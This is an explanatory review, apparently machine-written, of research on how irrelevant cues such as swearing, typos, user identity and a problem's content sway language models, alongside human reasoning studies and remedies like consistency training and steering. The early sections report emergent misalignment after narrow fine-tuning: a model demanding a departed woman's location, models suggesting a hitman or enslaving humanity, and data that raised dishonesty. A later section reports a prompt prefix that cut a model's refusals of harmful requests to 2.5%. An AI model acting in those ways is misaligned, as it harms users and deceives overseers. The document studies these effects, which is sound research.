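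The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Three models trained on these had error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on a new style doesn't in itself make a model less accurate, and a curt style doesn't have to lead to more mistakes.

### Swearing

A reply can be cold without being rude, though. The most direct test of whether training a model to be rude brings other faults is an informal experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Its author asked a model to explain topics taken from Wikipedia article titles, then had the replies rewritten with frequent swearing but the same facts and helpfulness. Two other models screened out replies that had become hostile or inaccurate, and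 the author fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the roughly 2,000 that remained.

On Betley's eight questions, the model mostly came across as someone who swears a lot. It told a bored user to stop being feeble and say what was boring. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed radical left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage, and argued for them by citing their benefits. When asked for a wish, it once asked for the complete FBI file on The Doors. Another time it made a request that would be frightening in any tone, demanding to know where a woman who had left was now living.

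The author read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst. The post gives the number of clearly malicious ones as "1075", evidently a typo for 10 out of 75, and counts two more as merely selfish. A model trained on the polite versions gave no malicious answers, so the rude but helpful training data brought some real malice with it. There was much less of it than one would expect from the judge's scores, and it was more ordinary than the insecure-code model's answers about enslaving humanity.

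These findings rest on one small model and largely on one person's reading of its answers. They also don't show whether swearing makes a model less accurate, since the eight questions have no correct answers. The author suggests that the effect may not require a change of character. The training might only make swear words more common, and text that follows a swear word tends to be coarser. One could test this by having the original model continue the fine-tuned model's answers from the first swear word onwards. If those continuations were just as bad, the swear words alone would account for the effect.

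*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* extends the idea by training a model on harmless answers about excrement. Most of the model's replies to other questions remained unobjectionable. The paper also cites an experiment that found emergent misalignment after training only on aesthetic preferences. If such mild data can have this effect, researchers need to know how reliably they can recognise misalignment.

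### What counts as a misaligned answer

The automatic judge in the profanity experiment was itself influenced by a spurious correlation. It gave low scores to harmless answers that contained swearing, and still did so, though less severely, after the author told it to ignore the language and judge only the content.

Other researchers ran into the same problem when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including fiction, customer service and database queries. The usual judge reported emergent misalignment in several of the models, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many had other faults instead. The model trained on fiction answered a question about scuba diving in a rambling literary style, and the one trained on database queries answered personal questions with database code. Another wrongly told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical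 socket, apparently out of ignorance.

They then told the judge what each model had been trained on and asked it to count only real changes in disposition. The rates fell sharply, though the finance and fiction models still showed traces of misalignment on certain kinds of question. This is a reason to doubt small misalignment rates from mild training data when nobody has read the answers. It casts little doubt on the insecure-code result, because an answer that recommends a hitman is hard to mistake for a stylistic habit.

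### Links that need no character

Some researchers describe these effects more cautiously as trait entanglement, which means only that a model's having one trait changes the probability that it has another. Warmth and agreement are entangled if training for one raises the other, whether or not the model represents a warm and agreeable person. Persona selection is one theory of what causes entanglement.

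One experimenter showed that the link between two traits can be quite arbitrary. The experimenter first trained a small set of removable extra weights that made Qwen2.5-3B write in capital letters, then trained the model itself to reply like an owl lover when these weights were attached but frozen, and normally when they were detached. After the experimenter discarded the extra weights, the model behaved normally until something else got it to write in capitals, such as a few examples or a reply that already began that way. It then also declared a love of owls. A plain instruction to use capitals had little of this effect. It is hard to think of a type of writer who combines these traits, so the link must have come from the training procedure alone.

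The experimenter also linked owls to bad financial advice, using Qwen2.5-7B. After fresh training on such advice, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. After training on two other kinds of bad advice, neither of which had been linked to owls, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The three kinds of bad advice must therefore share something inside the model, and a reckless or malicious character is an obvious candidate.

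A related procedure weakened existing links between traits. It reduced broad misalignment after training on bad financial advice from 50.9% to 26%, while the model learned the bad advice as readily as before. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that training only a model's last three layers can also teach the narrow lesson without spreading unsafe behavior. So even if traits go together because they did in the pre-training text, the training data alone does not fix the link between them.

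Askin and colleagues give the clearest example of a trained behaviour spreading when no character is involved. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two equally valid kinds of answer. They arbitrarily labelled one kind "aligned" and trained the network to give it everywhere. They then retrained the network to give the other kind for a single combination of subject and task. The second kind of answer spread to other subjects and, less strongly, to other tasks. Nothing in the sequences resembles a person or a motive, so some spread seems to occur simply because a network uses the same internal machinery for similar problems.

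The character account adds a prediction about which traits will appear together. If training on old bird names makes a model write like a nineteenth-century author, the model would also be expected to give a different number of American states. Shared machinery alone gives no reason to expect that link. Entanglement can describe the link after someone has found it, but it doesn't help predict the next one.

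People are not yet good at predicting these side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, and found 6,575 such datasets. They cite a real case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. When machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and tried to identify a behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. The search had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so the researchers' low score is not a fair test of the character account. The model's higher score suggests that the data contained clues the researchers missed.

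## Why can the same task be easy or hard for a model and a person alike?

A language model was better than researchers at predicting the side effects of training data, but on many other problems, models and people struggle with the same questions. The best-known example is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other?

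Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. You need to turn over the D, because its number might not be 3, and the 7, because its letter might be D. The F can't break the rule, which applies only to Ds, and neither can the 3, because other letters are allowed to have a 3 too. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% choose the right pair.

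Now suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

| Letters and numbers | People in a bar | Need to check? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Drinking beer | Yes |
| F | Drinking soda | No |
| 3 | Aged 25 | No |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Yes |

Many more people solve this version, although its logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect, in which people reason better when the subject matter supports the right conclusion than when it is arbitrary or contradicts their beliefs.

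### Content effects in early models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave three kinds of logic problem to people and to several models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

In the easiest task, a problem might begin "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and the right ending was "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models nearly always got these problems right, and the content made no significant difference.

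Content mattered more in syllogisms, where the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For instance, someone might argue that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion sounds right but does not follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept the same flawed argument if "write essays" becomes "are professors". The models were also biased towards accepting believable conclusions.

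On the card task, both people and models did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the models. Most people did no better than they would have by picking two cards at random. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

The similarity extended to individual problems. In the two easier tasks, models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was correct. On the card task, models and people made less similar mistakes. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. Models chose that pair less often and were more likely to include a card like the F. The models' mistakes also depended somewhat on how the researchers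 scored the answers.

### Reasoning models and the card task

Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Abe and colleagues tested some of these on 160 new card problems. Half used rules about duties, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and half used arbitrary rules. An answer counted as correct only if it named both of the right cards and no others. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the nine models:

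| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0 | 70.0 |

All nine models did better on the rules about duties, so training a model to reason does not by itself remove the content effect. But 70% on arbitrary rules is far above the human figure of under 10%. These are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may have a smaller gap or none.

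To study the mistakes, Abe and colleagues added "not" to some of the rules. If a card with a D must *not* have a 3, the cards to turn over are the D and the 3. People tend to choose those two with or without the "not", which suggests that they are picking the cards the rule mentions. Their choice is right only when the rule has the "not". The smaller gpt-oss model showed a similar pattern. On rules about duties, it picked the right card for the second half of the rule 95% of the time when that half contained "not" and 55% of the time when it didn't.

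On arbitrary rules, the larger gpt-oss model chose both necessary cards 95% of the time, so most of its errors came from adding a card that didn't need checking. People, by contrast, usually fail because they leave out the 7.

### Thinking time and the length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps, so researchers can measure how much work a model does on a problem and compare it with the time people need. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for seven kinds of problem. It measures the models' work in tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

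DeepSeek-R1 produced longer reasoning on problems that took people longer. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so either measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between kinds of problem, it was 0.97, though this is based on only seven data points. Arithmetic took people and the model the least effort, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

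In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the length of a model's reasoning may have little to do with solving the problem. They made gpt-oss-120b reason more, less or not at all, and its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. It also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones, which take people longer. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with long worked solutions.

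Hu and Wang (2026) ran a similar test in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* but interpret it differently. They found that the effort setting hardly changes the length of the reasoning on easy tasks such as arithmetic, and conclude that the setting mainly limits how long the reasoning can get. Varying it is therefore a weak test of whether longer reasoning helps. Removing the reasoning altogether is a stronger test, but a model that can already do a sum without written steps won't lose accuracy when they are removed.

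Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder type produced longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. Carrying slowed people down when the sums were in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words. The larger of the two models showed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing more when a problem looks hard would not easily explain.

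They also cite an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned to reason by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. The larger model had learned through rewards for correct answers, and the length of its reasoning correlated with human response times at 0.64. For the smaller models, the correlation was 0.34. If the match came from copying long solutions to hard problems, imitation should have preserved it better.

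Some problems look hard because of their form, so a model could learn to write more when it sees that form. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) avoids this by using problems that ask for the best explanation of two events. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance (the answer is the phone).

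Arthur gave 160 such problems to 120 people and eight models. After controlling for text length, the seven reasoning models' token counts correlated with the time people took, with coefficients between 0.23 and 0.55. The correlation for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was 0.20, not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's. Training in reasoning may therefore strengthen the correlation, but some of it was present without that training.

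People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. When at least three quarters of the models chose the right answer, 84.6% of people did too. When at least three quarters of the models failed, people scored 48.7%, which is no better than guessing between two options. Arthur interprets this as evidence of similar reasoning. However, a problem that both get wrong may have a doubtful official answer. The dataset's creators had also used an older language model to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart.

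### When people give up

People and models no longer match in effort when an attempt is going badly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using data from de Varda's study and the human experiments behind it. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models reasoned longer when they failed.

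One reason is that people often give up early. Among their failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed reasoning contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful reasoning of the same length. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this result compares models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, rather than one model's successful and failed attempts.

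The pattern was similar for questions about everyday situations, but less clear for questions about relations between things, where each model made only five to eight mistakes. Wang suggests that the expected results of further work, and their value, differ between people and models. Guessing can save time for a volunteer who is stuck on a puzzle, but stopping has little benefit for a model whose training rewarded only correct answers.

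### Common and rare text

A task can also be hard for a model for a reason that would hardly matter to a person working it out on paper. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that because language models learn by predicting internet text, the models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should not matter, such as forming an acronym. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

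The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

When a model is unsure which answer fits the prompt, it favours whatever people write most often. If it could tell perfectly, this preference would make no difference. GPT-4, for example, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. It was also much better at a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which is popular online, than at one that moves each letter 12 places, though the two are equally tedious to decode by hand.

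McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Written reasoning lets a model decode a cipher letter by letter instead of guessing a likely sentence, so the effect will probably keep shrinking as models check their work more reliably.

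### Irrelevant changes to the instructions

People who design questionnaires have long known that a question's wording affects the answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions to find out whether models are more sensitive to the changes. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in a text. For each version of the instructions, ten people judged each text, and five open-weight models each produced 100 answers.

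The researchers measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers, on a scale where 0 means no difference. These are some of the results for the offensiveness task:

| Change to the instructions | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction reworded | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 |
| "Be careful with your answer" added | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 |
| Typos in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 |
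| A different number of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 |

Most of the apparent change in people's answers, which is large whatever the researchers do, is noise. With only ten answers per text, two groups of people would differ noticeably even if they had read identical instructions. It matters more that the human figures vary little from row to row, while the models' figures range from almost nothing to more than a half.

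Li and colleagues conclude that replacing the labels affects both people and models, while typos and reversed labels affect people less. Still, reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and typos in the labels significantly changed their choices of emotion. A request to be careful also affected those choices but had little effect on the models. Unlike these changes, replacing the labels can alter the question, and someone with more categories to choose from should sometimes choose differently.

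Reasoning can make a model less sensitive to such details, but it also costs more money. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested changes in how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. With more reasoning, the strongest models' sensitivity fell to roughly that of people, who still respond to nudges. When there was a default option, GPT-5's cost was nearly 30 times higher at low reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

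Rudeness has a clearer effect on people than on models, whose accuracy it usually lowers by less than three points. In a randomised trial published in *Pediatrics* in 2015, Arieh Riskin and colleagues asked 24 neonatal intensive care teams to treat a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly worsened. A visiting expert made mildly rude remarks, unrelated to their work, to some teams and neutral remarks to the others. Judges who did not know which teams had heard the rude remarks gave those teams lower scores for diagnosis (2.6 against 3.2) and for procedures (2.8 against 3.3).

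The teams that heard the rude remarks also shared less information and asked for less help, which seems to explain part of the difference. A model that answers alone has no colleagues to share information with or ask for help. So even if a rude prompt and a rude visitor both lead to worse work, the causes may have little in common.

Accents can also affect people's judgement. In a 2010 experiment by Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar, listeners rated trivia statements as less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent, even though they knew the speaker was only passing on someone else's words. When the researchers told listeners that accents might affect their ratings, the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that people mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement is doubtful. The effect may be fragile,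 since Souza and Markman failed to find it in 2013.

### Hard tasks, copied mistakes or useful shortcuts

The simplest explanation is that the task itself is demanding. Multiplying large numbers takes more steps than adding small ones, for a model or a person. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that systems with different inner workings can divide their effort similarly if each has adapted to the task. Such adaptation is probably the best explanation for the match between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning, because the match was closer in models that learned from rewards for correct answers than in those that learned by imitation.

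The letter and drinker versions of the card task require the same logical steps, so the logic alone can't easily explain why one is harder. Lampinen and colleagues consider two other explanations. Models may have learned human mistakes from their training text, or both people and models may rely on cues that usually lead to the right answer.

Some evidence is consistent with copying. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found that larger models made more of the intuitive errors that people make, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. The larger models may have made more of them because they were better at imitating people, and post-training may then have taught ChatGPT to avoid them. But larger models would also be better at picking up useful cues, so this pattern doesn't rule out the other explanation.

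Copying people's mistakes probably doesn't explain gpt-oss-120b's errors on the card task. People leave out the 7, but the model usually includes the equivalent card and adds one too many. Text about the puzzle is also more likely to explain the right answer than to record someone's wrong one. Copying may still contribute to errors in smaller models, whose mistakes look more human.

A useful cue could produce a content effect without any copying. Suppose that in everyday text, nine out of ten believable conclusions are valid, and that a reasoner's logical check gives the right verdict four times out of five. If the check finds a believable conclusion invalid, the odds that it is valid are still 9 × ¼, or 2.25 to 1, so the reasoner is more likely to be right if it accepts the conclusion. In an experiment where half of the believable conclusions are invalid, the same reasoner would wrongly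 accept all the invalid ones. In an older study that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted believable but invalid conclusions about 90% of the time.

If the check were right 19 times out of 20, the odds would fall to 9 to 19, and the reasoner would reject the conclusion. So content should matter most when the logic is difficult, and less as a reasoner improves. This fits the small effect in the task about puddles and seas and the larger one in syllogisms. It also fits the cipher results, since a probable sentence is usually a good guess. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites supporting evidence from inside models that they learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world.

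The 30-point gap in gpt-oss-120b is harder to explain this way, because the model nearly always finds the cards that matter. Perhaps the meaning of an arbitrary rule is less clear to the model. Someone who reads "if D, then 3" as "D and 3 always go together" would need to check all four cards, but nobody would take the bar's rule to mean that all adults must drink.

An experimenter could train small networks on two kinds of artificial text to test whether a content effect comes from copying human mistakes or from using believability as a cue to validity. In the first kind, every argument is valid or correctly labelled as invalid, but believable conclusions are more often valid. A content effect in networks trained on this text could not have come from human mistakes. In the second kind, believable and unbelievable conclusions are valid equally often, but the text contains human-like mistakes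 about which ones are valid. A content effect in networks trained on this text would have to come from copying those mistakes.

People do worse at some tasks when they think them through, and testing models on these tasks is another way to find out whether a difficulty has the same cause in people and models. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) examined six such tasks. The researchers expected the limits that affect people to apply to models in three of them, including recognising images and learning patterns that are hard to put into words, and step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at these too. They expected those limits not to apply to models in the other three, where reasoning left the models' performance unchanged or improved it.

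## How can the unwanted effects be reduced without losing the useful ones?

Asking a model to reason step by step is the simplest remedy for an irrelevant cue. The large effects of threats and flattery on exam scores disappeared in the test where models had to reason first, though that test also differed in other ways. But reasoning takes time and money and makes some tasks harder, so researchers have also tried changing the training data, the model's activations and the instructions in the prompt.

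The difficulty for all of these remedies is that the same cue can be irrelevant to one request and relevant to another. A model that ignored a user's spelling of "color" would count pencils just as well, but if the user asked about a football, it would have to describe both the American football and the soccer ball because it couldn't use the American spelling to infer which one they meant.

### Balancing the training data

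In the invented forum, a typo lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer from 84% to 73%, because typos appeared in half of the careless threads and only a tenth of the careful ones. Suppose a developer adds typos to 320 of the 720 careful threads that had none and leaves the answers alone. Half of each type now contain a typo:

| | Careful threads | Careless threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
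| With a typo | 400 (360 correct) | 100 (60 correct) | 500 (420 correct) |
| Without a typo | 400 (360 correct) | 100 (60 correct) | 500 (420 correct) |

A correct answer follows in 84% of threads with or without a typo, so a model trained on this data gains nothing by using the typo. Missing capitals would still predict worse answers, because the developer changed only the typos. The change also removes a clue that would have helped the model with other tasks, for example judging which of two forum posts to trust.

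Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence patterns within each subject in the same way. They did not test this remedy, but they showed how uneven data can weaken safety training. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put an opening from a set of reasoning exercises before each request, the rate fell to 2.5%. The model's training data contained no refusals among those exercises. An opening from mathematics exercises raised the rate to 48%. Training examples of refusals probably need to come in many forms if refusals are to depend on what a user asks for.

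### Training on matched pairs

Developers can also train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue and should get the same answer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried this with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version. Models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The researchers then trained the models to give each dialect tweet the score its standard version had received.

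The gap narrowed for some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but less consistently when it compared two side by side. An employer ranking applicants would use the model in the second way. Telling the model to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the results varied between runs and with the wording of the instruction.

A score is easy to copy from one version to the other, but a written reply is not, because two equally good replies may have hardly a word in common. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare how good the replies are. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the reply. Where it should not, one version of their training minimises

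L = ½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the average scores that a reward model gives to the replies to the two prompts.

The reward model can itself be biased. It is trained only to compare replies to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The one that Demir and colleagues used scored the same reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person. If a reward model added half a point to every reply written for a man, equally good replies to a man and a woman would get scores half a point apart, and training would try to close that gap even though neither reply was better.

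One solution is to rewrite the man's reply to refer to a woman, changing "he" to "she" and so on, and score both replies under the woman's prompt. The second step is to do the reverse under the man's prompt. Any bonus attached to a prompt then applies to both replies and cancels out.

Demir and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning improved replies overall but widened the differences between groups. Their methods reduced those differences while preserving quality, and the models still adapted when race or gender was relevant. Much of this result depends on the labels, for which people must decide in advance when a difference matters. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal advice, since a model could suggest a salary of $90,000 to a woman and $100,000 to a man in two equally well-written replies.

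### What a model loses by ignoring cues

Consistency training doesn't need such labels. It takes the model's own response to a prompt without the cue and trains the model to respond the same way when the cue is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. Because the training examples come from the current model, they don't teach it outdated answers. But if the model behaves badly without the cue, they teach it to keep doing so.

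Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training also weakens the influence of correct hints. They applied four versions of it to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint. But on questions the models got wrong without a hint, hints naming the right answer lost about as much influence as hints naming another wrong answer.

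The training rewards ignoring the hint even when it is right. In the training examples, following the hint was also less accurate than guessing. It was right in 239 of 1,213 questions (about 20%), compared with 25% for a random choice among four options. Real users are presumably right more often than that. Gupta and colleagues cite another experiment in which the hints were right half the time and the training rewarded correct answers. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

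Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that accounted for whether the hint was correct. These preserved more of the benefit of correct hints but protected less against wrong ones. The same trade-off could affect cues about the user. For instance, a model trained to ignore garbled spelling might also ignore it in a message from someone having a stroke.

The protection was also narrow. The training hints always came before the question. On Llama, one method removed 82% of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of its tendency to follow similarly persuasive wrong hints placed after them. The methods worked less well on kinds of hint not used in training.

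After training, the model still used the part of the network through which hints affect its answer. When the researchers reset that part to its state without the hint, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. So the training seems to have reduced the influence of hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

### Changing the activations

Retraining affects every later conversation, but steering can be switched on for one user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used steering to make models retain what users had stated about themselves. In one of their 14,000 artificial conversations, a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, a hobby stereotyped as female. Probes showed that such topics could override the introduction. By the end of these conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had assigned the wrong gender to as many as 38.6% of users in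 some groups.

When the researchers steered the models towards the stated group, the models treated it as the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations and, for many groups, in every conversation. When the steering was too strong, the models replied with only the name of the group.

Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated an identity. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in replies to questions where identity mattered. The probe had learned "no information" from opening lines such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." The direction may therefore represent the user not stating an identity, rather than the model not assuming one. This is a serious limitation because most people don't begin a conversation by stating their race or age.

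*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tries to remove the effect of a cue without replacing it with another identity. For each kind of cue, Yan, Wu and Le averaged the difference in activations between conversations with and without it, which gave a direction v̂ of length one. While the model was replying, they changed its activations from h to

h′ = h − α(v̂ · h)v̂.

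This multiplies the part of h that lies along v̂ by 1 − α, so setting α to 1 removes that part completely. The strongest results, including the fall of about 13 percentage points in films associated with the cued race, came at α = 5. At that setting the multiplier is −4, so the method reverses the signal and makes it four times as large instead of just removing it.

At α = 5, the intervention reduced the cue's effect on Qwen3-8B's recommendations by up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes increased the effect. General ability fell only slightly with the intervention, by at most 2.8 points on MMLU, and by at most 0.6 points when α was 1.

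Removing one cue's effect without disturbing another was harder. In conversations with two kinds of cue, content associated with the targeted cue fell significantly in seven of 18 settings, and content associated with the other cue stayed the same in only three of those seven. The clearest success was on Mistral, where the share of films associated with the cued gender fell by 17 percentage points while the share associated with race hardly changed. On Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove the effect of race also removed much of the effect of age. Yan and colleagues point out that this could do harm, because a child should get films suitable for children. They regard the method as a way to study the effect and do not consider it ready for use in products.

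### Instructions in the prompt

Instructing the model is easier and doesn't require access to its activations. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no sign of who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, income, location and education. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. When the models guessed, they mostly described the writer as white, urban, well-off and highly educated.

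The researchers then added the instruction "Do not make assumptions based on stereotypes, generalizations, or vague language" and told the models to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were about education.

The improvement is partly due to the test's design. The original prompt required the models to choose between two options for each attribute and did not offer "Unknown", so a model that guessed was following the prompt. The test also measured only the guesses that models stated when asked. A model could write "Unknown" and still give a different salary recommendation to someone called Tyrone. To find out whether the instruction prevents this, researchers would have to add it to ordinary requests and compare the replies.

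A general instruction to be unbiased can make answers worse. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested models on questions where groups should be treated differently. For example, a synagogue may reasonably require its rabbi to be Jewish. Telling the models to be unbiased lowered their scores, and in some cases they abandoned correct factual answers. An instruction that only tells the model not to make unsupported guesses about the user carries less of this risk, because it doesn't ask the model to treat all groups the same.

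If an assistant has a memory, developers can also choose what to put in the prompt. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured three side effects of user profiles and stored memories in 13 models. On average, results were 46% worse for irrelevant personal references, 42% worse for narrowing the range of information and 62% worse for excessive agreement. Supplying a stored fact only when it is relevant to the request should reduce these effects, but whatever selects the facts can make the same mistakes as the model.

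### Checking, asking and showing

If an answer can be checked, the model should check it before considering who is asking. Llama 2 abandoned the correct answer to the problem about Janet's ducks more often when steering made it treat the user as educated. It would be safer for the model to solve the problem again from the question alone, without the user's profile or the disputed answer, and then compare the results. The user's expertise would count only if the model could not determine the answer itself. The second calculation takes little compute for a sum but may take a lot for a large program.

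When a necessary fact is missing, the choice is between guessing it and asking for it. Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs them c. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c.

If 90% of people who write "color" mean an American football when they say "football", and a wrong answer wastes ten seconds, guessing wastes one second on average. Asking which they mean would waste more time if the question takes five seconds to answer. But if someone asks for a dose of medicine without saying whether it is for a child, a wrong answer could do so much harm that the model should ask even if it is 99% sure.

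A third possibility is to show users what the model has inferred about them and let them correct it, as the TalkTuner dashboard does. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. A request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, might suggest something about the writer's job and health. The participants rated 215 such inferences and were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one that made them uncomfortable.

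Participants wanted to correct or remove the inferences that were wrong or gave a distorted picture. Other inferences were accurate but private, and some participants accepted these as long as they could limit who used them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's company doing so. To meet all of these wishes, a chatbot would need to let users correct inferences and limit who uses them, as well as delete them.

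The tool generated its own inferences, so its list may not match what ChatGPT used in its replies. The model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to check, since it may not mention the user even when the user's identity affects the answer. Correcting an inference also might not work, as the case of the man who mentioned clothing design shows. A good control would therefore need testing to confirm that changing an entry in the list changes the replies.

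### The cab-rank rule

Cargill wants AI to follow the barristers' cab-rank rule, under which everyone would get the best help available. As a barrister, she once went to court to have a sex offender's name removed from the register when his time on it was up. He was legally entitled to this, and the rule did not allow her to refuse the case.

Cargill's proposal allows the model to use what it learns about someone to improve its help, but not to make that help worse. A lawyer who notices that a client feels no remorse might warn him more firmly against missing a hearing, because the court is already unlikely to sympathise. Cargill objects to using the same impression as a reason to make less effort.

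The best argument for adapting to the person is that identical replies don't help everyone equally. A ten-year-old who asks how vaccines work needs simpler words than a nurse does. Adapting is harder when a request could be dangerous. A user's claim to be a chemist may be a good reason to give more detail, but anyone can make that claim, and refusing everyone else makes the help unequal.

One reader of Cargill's post, apparently a therapist, disagreed with her about the effect on society, arguing that if people get better help when they are kind and careful, they will have a constant incentive to behave that way. But an incentive works only if people know about it, and Cargill notes that users have no reliable way to find out what a model has inferred about them. The argument also applies only to conduct, and someone who gets a worse answer because of a dialect, a name or dyslexia has done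 nothing that needs improving.

### How to audit for an effect

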